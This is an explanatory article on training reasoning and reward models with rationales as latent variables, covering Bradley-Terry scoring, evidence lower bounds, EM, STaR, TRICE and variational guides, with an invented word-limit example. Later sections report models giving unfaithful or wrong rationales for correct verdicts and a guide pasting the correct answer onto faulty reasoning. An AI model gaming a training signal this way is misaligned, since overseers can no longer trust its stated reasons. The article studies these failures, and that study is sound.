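# Treating Reasoning as a Latent Variable in Reward Learning, and What Gets Lost

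## Rationales, latent variables and reward models: the background

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of another model. Developers use reward models mainly to train language models. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, because the reward model learns from human judgements. People say which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer, and their choice is called the preference label. Most datasets record only this label, not the person's reasons for it.

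Some reward models write out reasons before they give a verdict. The text a model writes before its answer or verdict is its rationale, also called a chain of thought, a reasoning trace or, when the model is judging something, a critique. The training data contain labels but usually no rationales, so anyone who trains such a model has to decide how to handle their absence. A common choice is to treat the rationale as a latent variable, a quantity that the model uses but the data do not record. Training then favours rationales that make the recorded label more likely. This tends to make verdicts more accurate, but it does not necessarily improve the rationales.

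### Scalar and generative reward models

The standard kind of reward model outputs a number and nothing else. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual construction: take a language model and add a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single score, r(x, A), for a prompt x and a response A. The score means little on its own. It gets a meaning from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, in which the probability that a person prefers A to B is

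P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)).

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 3 and 2 give A a probability of 0.73, and so do scores of 103 and 102. Training adjusts the scores to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of −log σ(score of the chosen response − score of the rejected one).

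A generative reward model is a language model that writes its judgement in words. Its prompt contains the user's request, the response or responses to assess, and instructions, typically to write a short explanation followed by a verdict in a fixed format, such as the letter A or B. Training algorithms still need a number, and one way to get it, described in *Reward Auditor* (2025), is to take the log-probability that the model assigns to the letter "A" at the point where the verdict is due. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes pairwise from pointwise models. A pairwise model reads both responses together and writes one rationale comparing them, while a pointwise model reads each response alone and writes a rationale and a score for each.

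Sources disagree on whether written rationales improve reward models. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits written critiques with better robustness and accuracy, while *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that generative reward models tend to do worse than scalar ones on reward-model benchmarks. A person can also read a rationale and object to it, whereas a score of 3 doesn't show what produced it. This is useful only if the rationale is a good guide to the verdict.

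### One objective for answers and preferences

Much of the mathematics comes from work on questions with known answers. Write x for the question, z for the rationale and y for the correct answer. The model writes z and then an answer, so its overall probability of reaching y is an average over every rationale it might have written:

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) p(y|x,z).

This is the marginal likelihood. The factor p(z|x) is the prior over rationales, the probability that the model writes z before it knows the label. The factor p(y|x,z) is the probability of the right answer given the question and z. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) points out that going through z helps when each of these two steps is easier to model than going directly from question to answer. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the objective doesn't score intermediate thoughts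 because developers usually care about the final answer and the correctness of those thoughts is hard to judge.

A preference label can serve as an answer. Let x be the prompt together with both responses, and let y be "A is better". A pairwise judge is then solving a problem with two possible answers, so any method that trains on answers can also train on preferences. Feng and colleagues object that a human preference is a relative judgement between two responses, and that treating it as a fact for the model to get right discards the probabilistic structure that Bradley-Terry was built to capture. The objection has some merit, since two careful people can label the same pair differently, whereas a sum has only one correct answer. But the formula can still represent this disagreement, because p(y|x) is a probability and can take any value between 0 and 1.

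The word "latent" also has a second use in this literature. A rationale is latent only in that the data do not record it; the text is ordinary prose. "Latent reasoning" usually refers to models that reason in vectors, long lists of numbers that no one can read. Coconut, for example, feeds a model's last internal state back in as its next input, without producing a word in between. *ReGuLaR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compresses written reasoning into a short series of such vectors to save computation. Its training data include the written reasoning, so the vectors are unobserved rather than the text, nearly the reverse of the situation with preference labels.

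### A worked example

Suppose a prompt sets a word limit that only response A keeps to, and the label is "A is better" than response B. Suppose also that a pairwise judge can write only three rationales. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Rationale | Prior | Probability of the label, given the rationale | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the words | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.226 |
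| "A's bullet list is tidier" | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.750 |
| Praises B's detail | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.024 |

The products add up to 0.84, which is the marginal likelihood. Its natural logarithm is −0.174. Dividing each product by 0.84 gives the last column, the posterior over rationales:

p(z|x,y) = p(z|x) p(y|x,z) / p(y|x).

The posterior is the prior reweighted by how well each rationale predicts the label. The rationale praising B's detail predicts the label badly, so its probability falls from 0.10 to 0.024. The other two rationales gain a little. One of them, the remark about the bullet list, ends up with three quarters of the probability, although it has nothing to do with the word limit.

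The sum can be done by hand for three rationales, but a real model has a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which allows around 10^470 different rationales of 100 tokens each. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) identifies this as the central difficulty, because the exact posterior has the full sum as its denominator. Training methods differ mostly in how they avoid computing this sum.

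### Guides and lower bounds

One way round the sum is to sample a few rationales from somewhere convenient and correct for the choice. A guide, written q(z|x,y), is a model that proposes rationales after seeing the label. It might be the same language model with the answer added to its prompt as a hint. Because the guide and the model write different rationales at different rates, each sample carries an importance weight,

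w(z) = p(z|x) p(y|x,z) / q(z|x,y),

and the average of w over the guide's samples is exactly p(y|x), provided the guide can propose every rationale that matters.

Training works with log p(y|x), however, and the logarithm of an average is awkward to estimate from samples. The usual substitute is the average of the logarithms, which can never be larger. That gives the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. In the form that Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, apply to reasoning, and with a single reference answer, it is

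log p(y|x) ≥ E_q[log w(z)] = E_q[log p(y|x,z)] − KL(q(z|x,y) ‖ p(z|x)).

E_q means the average over rationales drawn from the guide. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two match. So the bound rises when the guide proposes rationales that predict the label, and falls when it proposes ones the model itself would rarely write. The gap between the bound and the true value is KL(q(z|x,y) ‖ p(z|x,y)), which measures how far the guide is from the posterior.

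If the proposal in the example is the prior, the weights are the probabilities of the label, and the bound is 0.20 × log 0.95 + 0.70 × log 0.90 + 0.10 × log 0.20 = −0.245, compared with a true value of −0.174. Most of the shortfall comes from the rare rationale that praises B, because log 0.20 is −1.61.

Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, tightened the bound by drawing K samples and averaging their weights before taking the logarithm:

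L(K) = E_q[log((w(z₁) + … + w(z_K)) / K)].

With one sample, the bound equals the ELBO. Burda and colleagues proved that the bound never loosens as the number of samples K grows, and that it approaches log p(y|x) if the weights are bounded. In the example, two draws from the prior give a bound of −0.197, because a second draw usually reduces the effect of a poor first one.

A guide equal to the posterior makes every weight 0.84 and closes the gap completely, even with one sample. Another guide might propose word-counting half the time, the bullet-list remark 45% of the time and praise for B 5% of the time. A person would probably prefer this guide to the posterior, because it brings up the word limit far more often, but its one-sample bound is −0.378, which is worse than using the prior. The bound is highest when the guide proposes the bullet-list remark three times out of four, because that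 is the remark's probability under the posterior.

These bounds apply unchanged to a pairwise judge, which compares two responses in one rationale, but not to a pointwise judge, which gives each response its own rationale. Feng and colleagues show that in the pointwise case the Bradley-Terry probability becomes a ratio, with an average over rationales in the numerator and a sum of two averages in the denominator. The logarithm of this ratio is the log of the numerator minus the log of the denominator. Subtracting a lower bound on the second term gives an upper bound on its negative, so using lower bounds for both terms doesn't bound the total. Their method instead estimates the gradient of the ratio directly from samples. The single objective therefore has to be rebuilt for pointwise judges.

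### Expectation-maximization and policy gradients

Expectation-maximization, or EM, alternates between two steps. The E-step samples rationales from the current posterior, so that they fit the label. The M-step trains the model to produce them:

E-step: z ~ p_old(z|x,y). M-step: choose new parameters that maximize the average of log p_new(z,y|x) over those samples.

Suppose the M-step in the example can change the prior freely and leaves the probabilities of the label alone. The new prior is then the old posterior, and the marginal likelihood rises from 0.84 to 0.895. STaR and TRICE, two early methods for training on missing rationales, are approximate versions of this loop. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, who built TRICE, derive the identity behind it. Where the answer can be read mechanically off the rationale, the gradient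 of the objective (the direction in which to move the parameters) is

∇ log p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x,y) ∇ log p(z|x).

Each rationale gets pushed up in proportion to its posterior probability.

Policy-gradient methods come from reinforcement learning. The model samples a rationale from its own prior and gives a verdict, and a rule assigns a reward R, for instance 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if not. The update raises the probability of the sampled text in proportion to its reward:

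∇ E[R] = E[R ∇ log p(z,v|x)],

where v is the verdict the model gave. GRPO, a widely used variant, scores each sample against others drawn for the same prompt, by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation. If six verdicts out of eight match the label, the six matching samples each score +0.58 and the other two −1.73. A sample that counted the words and a sample that admired the bullet points get the same +0.58.

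The two families are more similar than their terminology suggests. *From Language to Programs* (Guu, Pasupat and colleagues, 2017) showed that when the reward is 1 for the right result and 0 otherwise, the expected reward on an example equals its marginal likelihood. In the word-limit case, both are 0.84. Over a whole dataset, reinforcement learning maximizes the sum of these numbers, while maximum likelihood maximizes their product, which gives more weight to examples the model is unlikely to get right. *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2025) goes further and derives reinforcement learning over rationales as a form of EM.

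### What a label leaves undetermined

For any two rationales, the definition of the posterior gives

p(z₁|x,y) / p(z₂|x,y) = [p(z₁|x) / p(z₂|x)] × [p(y|x,z₁) / p(y|x,z₂)].

The label enters only through the last factor. For word-counting against the bullet-list remark, that factor is 0.95/0.90, about 1.06, so the label is very weak evidence for the better reason. If the exact EM step above is repeated with the probabilities of the label held fixed, word-counting overtakes the bullet-list remark in round 24, and only because of its 0.05 advantage in the table. If both figures were 0.90, the odds would stay at 2 to 7. The label cannot distinguish two rationales that predict it equally well. A better guide or a tighter bound doesn't help, since both only approximate a quantity that is already the same for the two. Any preference the trained model has between them comes from its prior or from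 accidents of training.

Researchers met this problem well before chatbots, in semantic parsing, where a system translates a sentence into a small program and the training data record only the program's output. *Neural Symbolic Machines* (2016) gives an example. When the question is where someone died, a program that looks up the place of birth gives the right answer for anyone who was born and died in the same town. Guu and colleagues found that, in a dataset of instructions for moving objects around, an average of at least 1,600 programs per example produced the recorded result. Almost none of them captured what the instructions meant, and they called those that didn't "spurious programs". They also noticed that training makes the problem worse, because a spurious program that starts with 100 times the probability of the correct one receives about 99% of the gradient and keeps being sampled.

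A two-way label is an especially weak filter for rationales. Suppose half of a model's rationales are sound and always lead to the right answer, and the other half amount to guessing. With a thousand possible answers, about one right answer in a thousand would rest on a guess, but with only two, a third would. Wang, Wang and colleagues make this argument about preference data, and report that 20–30% of the correct verdicts from several leading judges came with flawed critiques. In one example, a judge compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It picks the right one for its structure and calls both factually correct, although the human critic had marked the other down for historical errors.

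Training on many labels helps to the extent that rival rationales predict different labels for some of the comparisons. The bullet-list habit, for example, will fail as soon as the tidier response is the one that breaks the word limit. *Weakly-supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (2017) relied on this idea for a task with true-or-false labels, where each sentence appeared with four different images. A program that was right by luck would have to be lucky on all four, which would happen one time in sixteen if each case were a coin toss. Preference datasets could include similar sets of comparisons, built so that the tidier response is sometimes the one that breaks the limit. Ordinary datasets don't guarantee such comparisons. If the people or models that write tidy lists also keep to word limits, the two rationales will keep predicting the same labels however much data arrives.

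### Soundness, faithfulness and calibration

An instrumental rationale raises the probability of the label, which is all the objectives above require. Readers want a rationale to have other properties. These are easy to confuse with one another, but a model can have any one of them without the others.

Soundness is whether the reasons given are good reasons for the verdict, judged against a reference such as a human critique. In the example, counting the words is sound because the two responses differ in whether they keep to the word limit. The remark about the bullet list may well be true, but it is a poor reason to prefer A when B has ignored an explicit instruction. Judging soundness requires information beyond the label. Outcome-only training, which scores the final verdict but not the rationale, has no such information.

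A rationale is faithful if the verdict depends on the reasons it gives. A judge might choose A for its tidy bullets and then write a correct word count as its rationale, which would be sound but unfaithful. The marginal likelihood does not reveal this either. If 0.84 replaced 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20 in the table, the judge would be ignoring its rationale entirely, but the marginal likelihood would still be 0.84. Phan and colleagues read the answer from a closing line of the rationale, such as "The answer is (a)", so the answer depends on the text by construction, but possibly only on that line. Testing faithfulness requires changing the reasons and checking whether the verdict changes.

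A judge is calibrated if, for example, the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Calibration is a property of many verdicts taken together and doesn't explain why any one of them was right. If a judge writes rationales, its confidence can be measured as an average over rationales or after a single one. The judge in the example gives A a probability of 0.84 on average, but 0.95, 0.90 or 0.20 on a single run, depending on which rationale it wrote. Calibration also depends on the training objective. Suppose people prefer A in 84% of comparisons like this one. The expected log-likelihood is then highest when the judge gives A a probability of 0.84. A reward of one point per matching verdict instead favours certainty, because a judge that picks A every time agrees with people in 84% of cases, while one that picks A 84% of the time agrees in 73%.

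## STaR and TRICE: expectation-maximization over missing rationales

Researchers treated rationales as latent variables before language models could write them. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016), Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola combined two neural networks. One selected a few phrases from a review, and the other predicted the reviewer's rating from those phrases alone. The data contained ratings but no marked phrases, so the choice of phrases was a latent variable. Because a language model can write any text instead of only selecting from the input, its rationales are more useful, but the posterior over them is much harder to sample from.

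### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), which trains a language model on its own rationales. The model starts with about ten worked examples in its prompt and writes a rationale and an answer for every question in the dataset. STaR discards the rationales that led to wrong answers and fine-tunes the original model on the rest. The fine-tuned model then writes the next set, and the loop repeats until accuracy stops improving.

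When the model answers a question incorrectly, STaR prompts it again with the correct answer as a hint. If the new rationale leads to that answer, STaR adds it to the training set without the hint, as if the model had come up with it unaided. Zelikman and colleagues call this step rationalization.

The filter is a rough E-step and the fine-tuning is a rough M-step. The E-step is rough partly because STaR uses greedy decoding. The model always takes the most probable next token, so each question yields one rationale rather than a random sample. If greedy decoding picked the most probable of the three rationales in the word-limit example, the model would write the remark about the bullet list every time. That remark usually leads to the recorded label, so it would pass the filter, and the model would never train on a rationale that counts the words.

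Zelikman and colleagues chose greedy decoding for a practical reason. EM calls for wider sampling, but when they sampled more randomly, the model more often reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, and training on that reasoning made it worse. In arithmetic, the written working gradually became meaningless and progress stalled.

The model was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five possible answers, STaR reached 72.5% accuracy, compared with 60.0% for GPT-J fine-tuned to answer directly and 73.0% for GPT-3, which is roughly 30 times larger. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, STaR reached only 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for direct answers.

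Zelikman and colleagues also had twenty crowdworkers rank explanations for questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training. The crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's explanation above the untrained model's than the reverse. They also preferred it to explanations written by people, but the human explanations were of poor quality. In one version of the human dataset, a single sentence about rivers and valleys appeared over 400 times. Some of the model's correct answers came with rationales that didn't explain them. For example, when asked where a small dog would bark after a squirrel ran home, the model correctly answered "tree" but gave the rationale that squirrels are not small dogs.

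Zelikman and colleagues warn that binary decisions, which include preferences, let many poor rationales through the filter, and they leave the problem of removing these rationales open. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) still presents the same loop for training judges. STaR may also harm calibration. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes it as an "accuracy-first" method that often makes a model's confidence less reliable.

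### How TRICE works

Phan and colleagues kept the idea of training on successful rationales but replaced the greedy E-step with one that approaches the true posterior. In their main setting, the answer depends only on how the rationale ends. Write c(z,y) = 1 if rationale z ends in the right answer and 0 otherwise. The posterior is then

p(z|x,y) = p(z|x) c(z,y) / p(y|x),

which is the prior with every failed rationale removed and the rest scaled up to total 1. Because the gradient is an average over this distribution, one good sample per question is enough for an unbiased update. TRICE gets its samples as follows.

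1. Before training, a model writes one rationale for each question, usually with the right answer in its prompt, and the algorithm stores it.
2. At each training step, the current model writes a new rationale for every question in the batch, without a hint.
3. If the new rationale reaches the right answer, it replaces the stored one. If not, the stored one stays.
4. The update makes the stored rationales more probable, skipping any question that still has no successful one.

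The replacement rule is a case of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that reach a difficult distribution through a series of small random changes. When the label probabilities are not simply 0 or 1, the rule accepts a new rationale z′ in place of z with probability

min(1, p(y|x,z′) / p(y|x,z)).

In the word-limit example, if the stored rationale is the word count, a proposed bullet-list remark replaces it with probability 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, and proposed praise for B replaces it with probability 0.21. A proposal that predicts the label better than the stored rationale always replaces it. If the model stopped changing and the process ran for a long time, the bullet-list remark would be stored 75% of the time, which is its posterior probability.

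In practice the model keeps changing, so a stored rationale can become outdated. With a 0-or-1 rule, a rationale is replaced after 1/p(y|x) visits on average. If the model gets a question right one time in twenty, the same rationale stays in place for about twenty visits.

TRICE also learns from failures, through a device called a control variate: a quantity that averages zero and cancels some of the noise in an estimate. Over a model's own samples, ∇ log p(z|x) averages exactly zero. TRICE can therefore subtract a multiple of it, computed on the new rationale z′, without changing the expected update:

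gradient = ∇ log p(stored z|x) − β ∇ log p(z′|x).

The factor β is an estimate of how often new rationales succeed, based on the other questions in the batch. If β is 0.84 and the new rationale succeeds, it is also the stored one, so the two terms combine to raise its probability with a weight of 0.16. If it fails, the update raises the probability of the stored rationale with a weight of 1 and lowers that of the failed one with a weight of 0.84. As the model approaches perfect accuracy on the training questions, the variance of the update falls to zero.

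A rationale counts as "failed" if its final answer is wrong, regardless of the quality of its steps. If nine steps are good and an error in the tenth makes the answer wrong, training lowers the probability of the whole rationale. It also raises the probability of a muddled rationale that ends with the correct answer.

### Results on BIG-Bench Hard and GSM8K

Phan and colleagues tested TRICE in 2023 on PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model. Newer models have since overtaken it, so the comparison between methods now matters more than the scores. The researchers kept the model's weights fixed and trained only a "soft prompt", a sequence of vectors placed before the question. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of 27 reasoning tasks, most of which had 150 training examples in this experiment. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly. STaR, rejection sampling and TRICE all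 started from example rationales that the model had written itself.

| Method | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.0 | 53.5 |
| Rejection sampling | 64.6 | 77.9 |
| TRICE without the control variate | 67.8 | 72.8 |
| TRICE with the control variate | 72.8 | 74.7 |
| Direct answers, no rationale | 70.4 | 19.4 |
| Training on human-written rationales | not tested | 58.6 |

TRICE beat STaR on both. One reason is that STaR trains for many steps on a fixed set of rationales. On 19 of the 27 tasks, its final training loss was below 0.01, so the model had nearly memorized the rationales. Greedy decoding then reproduced the same ones in the next round, so nothing new entered the training set. STaR's objective also gives little weight to questions the model rarely gets right.

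The case for TRICE over rejection sampling is weaker. The rejection sampling baseline generates four new rationales per question and trains on those that lead to the correct answer, using a batch a quarter of the size to keep compute equal. It scored lower than TRICE on BIG-Bench Hard but about three points higher on GSM8K, without any memory or control variate. On BIG-Bench Hard, only the full version of TRICE did better than training the model to answer without a rationale.

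The starting examples sometimes mattered more than the algorithm. When TRICE began from human-written examples, its BIG-Bench Hard average rose to 76.7%. Its score rose from 2% to 59% on a multistep arithmetic task, and from 50% to 96% on a task of tracking three shuffled objects. EM can only reweight rationales the model already writes, so it can't help much when the prior produces almost no good ones.

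On GSM8K, TRICE outperformed training on human-written rationales. Phan and colleagues suggest that much of what a model learns by imitation is style, because specifying how a person phrases an argument takes far more information than specifying the argument itself.

### Right answers for wrong reasons

By the end of training, TRICE had found a rationale that led to the correct answer for 98.8% of the BIG-Bench Hard training questions, compared with 91.6% for STaR. Phan and colleagues call these rationales "valid", but they did not formally evaluate the reasoning, and they saw rationales that gave bad reasons for correct answers.

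In one puzzle, loquats are the cheapest fruit, plums cost less than apples, and the task is to name the second most expensive fruit. The trained model wrote that apples cost more than plums but less than loquats, which contradicts the puzzle, and then gave the correct answer, plums.

In a subtler example from GSM8K, Jamie Grey's surname has four letters, Bobbie's would be twice as long as Jamie's if it lost two letters, and Samantha's is three letters shorter than Bobbie's. The model counted five letters in "Grey", doubled that to ten, and forgot to add the two letters back. Bobbie's surname does have ten letters, because twice four plus two is ten, so the model still reached the correct answer of seven for Samantha's. TRICE would reinforce this rationale as strongly as a correct derivation.

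Phan and colleagues found that such cases were much less common on GSM8K than on BIG-Bench Hard, and they attribute the difference to the number of possible answers. In one BIG-Bench Hard task, the model only has to decide whether an argument is valid. One of the starting rationales that passed the filter for this task repeats a premise of the argument and then correctly declares the argument invalid, though the premise doesn't support that verdict. After training from such examples, TRICE scored 66% on the task, STaR 55% and rejection sampling 47%. Guessing would score about 50%.

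### Choosing rationales when the label is a human score

Lee, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in LLMs by Expectation Maximization*, moved the comparison from questions with answers to human ratings. A model reads a response, writes an evaluation and predicts the score that a person gave. Training keeps an evaluation only if the predicted score matches exactly. Lee and colleagues compared three ways to write the evaluations:

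- Rejection sampling gives the model one or more tries without a hint.
- STaR gives it one try without a hint and, if that fails, one with the human score in the prompt.
- Prompt posterior sampling always includes the human score, with the instruction "Evaluate the response as if its score was" and the number.

They ran five rounds of training on five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. One dataset, HelpSteer2, has ratings from 0 to 4 for five qualities of a response. The results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model show how often the predicted score matched the human one, in percent, at each method's best:

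| Quality rated | Before training | Rejection sampling, 1 try | Rejection sampling, up to 5 tries | STaR | Prompt posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 30.4 | 30.0 | 34.3 | 36.9 | 37.7 |
| Correctness | 28.3 | 26.6 | 27.9 | 40.5 | 43.9 |
| Coherence | 36.8 | 34.3 | 37.6 | 62.7 | 67.6 |
| Complexity | 15.9 | 22.7 | 40.4 | 51.0 | 51.6 |
| Verbosity | 23.1 | 42.8 | 58.4 | 59.0 | 59.0 |

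Across all five models, prompt posterior sampling scored highest in 22 of the 25 HelpSteer2 comparisons, but its average lead over STaR was only 1.7 points, and half of the differences were 0.8 points or less. On a second dataset, of summaries rated from 1 to 7, it scored highest in 15 of 20 comparisons. Its advantage disappeared when Lee and colleagues halved the training set to 1,000 examples, and STaR then did better on three of the five qualities.

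Prompt posterior sampling kept fewer evaluations than STaR and still tended to do better, so the amount of training data doesn't explain its lead. Lee and colleagues credit better rationales, but their direct evidence is thin. For the Qwen model's correctness ratings, the evaluations grew to about 130 words, compared with fewer than 120 under STaR, and one example shows a confused evaluation turning into a sensible one. In other cases, the evaluations got shorter as accuracy rose.

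Some of the gains look more like learning how people use the scale. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model matched the human score for a summary's coherence only 5% of the time, well below the 14% expected from random guessing on a seven-point scale. After training, it matched 73% of the time. The model may have made that jump without becoming much better at recognizing coherent writing, by learning which scores people usually give and writing evaluations to fit them. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2, without this training, matched people's helpfulness scores for summaries 12% of the time, which also suggests that the difficulty lies partly in the raters' habits. Accuracy alone can't show whether a model has become a better judge of summaries or has only learned those habits.

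Hints have worked poorly elsewhere. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* reports that, in preliminary experiments, models shown the answer often wrote incorrect reasoning and then stated the correct answer. Phan and colleagues dropped the hint from TRICE's starting rationales on GSM8K because it slowed training and worsened results. Lee and colleagues don't expect hints to help much in complex mathematics, and chose rating tasks because a score gives the model strong guidance about what to write.

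That guidance changes what the model learns, because none of the three schemes applies importance weights. A model trained on hinted rationales learns to imitate the rationales it writes when given the score. This could improve soundness. If a hint made the judge in the word-limit example count words half the time, about half of the training rationales would count words, compared with 23% under the exact posterior. But a hint could just as easily produce more remarks about tidy bullets, and the filter would accept those too.

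### Spending samples where they are scarce

A fixed number of tries per question has its own bias. Easy questions yield many successful rationales and hard ones few, so the training set fills up with easy questions. The paper on gradient variance gives each question its own number of tries. Leaving aside a correction for hopeless questions, the number is proportional to

G / √p,

where p is the share of tries that succeed and G measures how strongly the successful rationales would change the model.

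If two questions have equal G and success rates of 64% and 4%, splitting 40 tries evenly gives about 13 successes on the easy question and fewer than one on the hard one. The formula instead assigns 8 tries to the easy question and 32 to the hard one, which gives about 5 and 1.3 successes. The correction then reduces the tries for questions the model almost never solves, because some of those questions have faulty labels.

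For a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy over five benchmarks from 36.4% to 39.6% with rejection sampling, and from 38.1% to 40.4% with GRPO. Training was also two to four times faster, measured in updates. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the final gains were under one percentage point.

The possible savings are smaller with preference labels. A judge that guesses between two responses succeeds half the time, so success rates mostly lie between 50% and 100%. Within that range, and with equal G, the formula gives the hardest comparison at most 1.4 times as many tries as the easiest. When the judge is guessing, the additional successes are lucky guesses.

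### Exact EM on the word-limit example

All of these methods try to get better samples from the posterior or to get them more cheaply. The word-limit example is small enough to show what perfect sampling would achieve. Each round replaces the prior with the posterior and leaves the probabilities of the label alone. After t rounds, the odds of word-counting against the bullet-list remark are

(0.20 / 0.70) × (0.95 / 0.90)^t.

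| Round | Counts the words | Bullet-list remark | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.840 |
| 1 | 0.226 | 0.750 | 0.895 |
| 5 | 0.272 | 0.728 | 0.914 |
| 10 | 0.329 | 0.671 | 0.916 |
| 23 | 0.498 | 0.502 | 0.925 |
| 24 | 0.511 | 0.489 | 0.926 |
| 50 | 0.810 | 0.190 | 0.941 |

The odds pass 1 when t exceeds log 3.5 / log(0.95/0.90), which is 23.2, so word-counting takes the lead in round 24. In the first round the bullet-list remark also gains, from 0.70 to 0.75. Exact EM never lowers the marginal likelihood, and *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* establishes a similar guarantee for its reward-based version. The guarantee holds in every round, but it does not determine which rationale gains.

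The training curve would barely show the later change. Between rounds 1 and 24, the share of word-counting more than doubles, while the marginal likelihood rises by only 0.03. A developer who follows STaR's procedure and stops when performance levels off might well stop around round 5, when the bullet-list remark is still at 73%. Real training doesn't follow this schedule, because a network shares parameters across questions and takes many small steps, but the signal favouring the better reason is just as weak.

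Under TRICE's 0-or-1 rule, even that weak signal disappears between two complete rationales that end in the right answer, because both predict it with probability 1 and their relative odds never change. Exact EM on a single question can favour word-counting only as a general habit, because rationales that include a word count end in the right answer slightly more often than rationales that praise the bullets.

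## Variational Reasoning: guides that see the answer

Rejection sampling and TRICE work only if the model reaches the right answer reasonably often without help. If it solves a problem one time in a thousand, rejection sampling discards about 999 rationales for each one it keeps. A guide sees the answer before it writes, so it could propose a successful rationale almost every time. Zhou and colleagues prove that the ideal guide, which equals the posterior, would also give the least noisy estimate of the expected reward in reinforcement learning.

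A guide samples rationales from a different distribution than the model does, so each rationale needs an importance weight w(z). One guide in the word-limit example proposes word-counting 50% of the time, the bullet-list remark 45% of the time and praise for B 5% of the time. Word-counting gets a weight of 0.20 × 0.95 / 0.50 = 0.38, the bullet-list remark gets 1.40 and praise for B gets 0.40. The low weight on word-counting corrects for the guide proposing it more often than the posterior would. With enough samples, training on the weighted rationales is the same as training on the posterior. But the weights become very erratic over the hundreds or thousands of tokens in a real rationale.

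### Empty rationales and pasted answers

Before settling on TRICE, Phan and colleagues tried reweighted wake-sleep, a 2015 algorithm that trains a guide and a model together. For each question, it draws several rationales from the guide and rescales their weights to sum to 1. It then raises each rationale's probability, under both the model and the guide, in proportion to its weight. In some runs, the rationales shrank until they were empty.

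The cause lies in how the weight depends on length. A language model writes one token at a time, so the weight of a rationale that reaches the right answer is a product with one factor per token:

w(z) = Π_t p(z_t | x, earlier tokens) / q(z_t | x, y, earlier tokens).

Where the guide and the model disagree, most factors are below 1, because the guide mostly picks tokens to which it gives a higher probability than the model does. Occasional larger factors keep the average at exactly 1. Suppose every token is a choice between two words, which the guide picks with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and the model with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5. The factor is then 0.83 in 60% of cases and 1.25 in the other 40%, which averages to 1, but the weight of a typical rationale shrinks by a factor of 0.98 per token. A typical 10-token rationale has a weight of 0.82, a typical 100-token rationale 0.13, and a typical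 1,000-token rationale about two billionths. At 1,000 tokens, fewer than one sample in a thousand has a weight above 1.

A batch of about eight samples will almost never include one of the rare long rationales with a huge weight. The short rationales therefore get most of the weight unless they are much less likely to reach the right answer, which may not be the case when a judge is choosing between two responses. A judge that writes nothing and guesses is right half the time, so its weight is about 0.5. In the invented example above, a 100-token rationale that always leads to the right verdict typically gets a weight of 0.13.

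Phan and colleagues could sometimes prevent the empty rationales with careful initialization and tuning of the learning rate, but then the guide learned to copy the model's usual reasoning, mistakes included, and put the correct answer at the end. In one GSM8K problem, a man buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raises its value by 150%. The correct profit is $70,000. The guide took 150% of $80,000 as the house's new value, calculated a loss of $10,000, and then answered 70000. The model, which was not given the answer, wrote nearly the same reasoning and answered -10000.

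Phan and colleagues measured this in one run with the KL divergence between the guide and the model, which was about 0.61 nats over the reasoning and 42.5 nats over the final answer. A nat is a factor of e (about 2.7) in probability, so on a typical sample the guide gave the reasoning 1.8 times the probability that the model did, and the final answer about 3 × 10^18 times. Knowing the answer had changed almost nothing in the guide's writing except the final answer.

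Exact importance weights would give these samples almost no influence on training, since the model would almost never write that ending. But reweighted wake-sleep rescales the weights for each question, so only their relative sizes matter. If every rationale in the batch ends in a pasted answer, the weights add up to 1 after rescaling, however tiny they were before, and training reinforces the pasting.

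### How Variational Reasoning weights its samples

Zhou and colleagues returned to trained guides in 2025. Their guide is a copy of the base model that reads the question together with a hint containing the correct answer, and then writes a rationale. The reasoning model trains on the multi-sample bound L(K) of Burda and colleagues, whose gradient is

∇L(K) = E_q[Σ_k ρ_k ∇ log p(z_k, y|x)], where ρ_k = w(z_k) / (w(z₁) + … + w(z_K)).

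The weights also add up to 1 for each question, so if K is 1, the only weight is 1 and the model simply imitates the guide.

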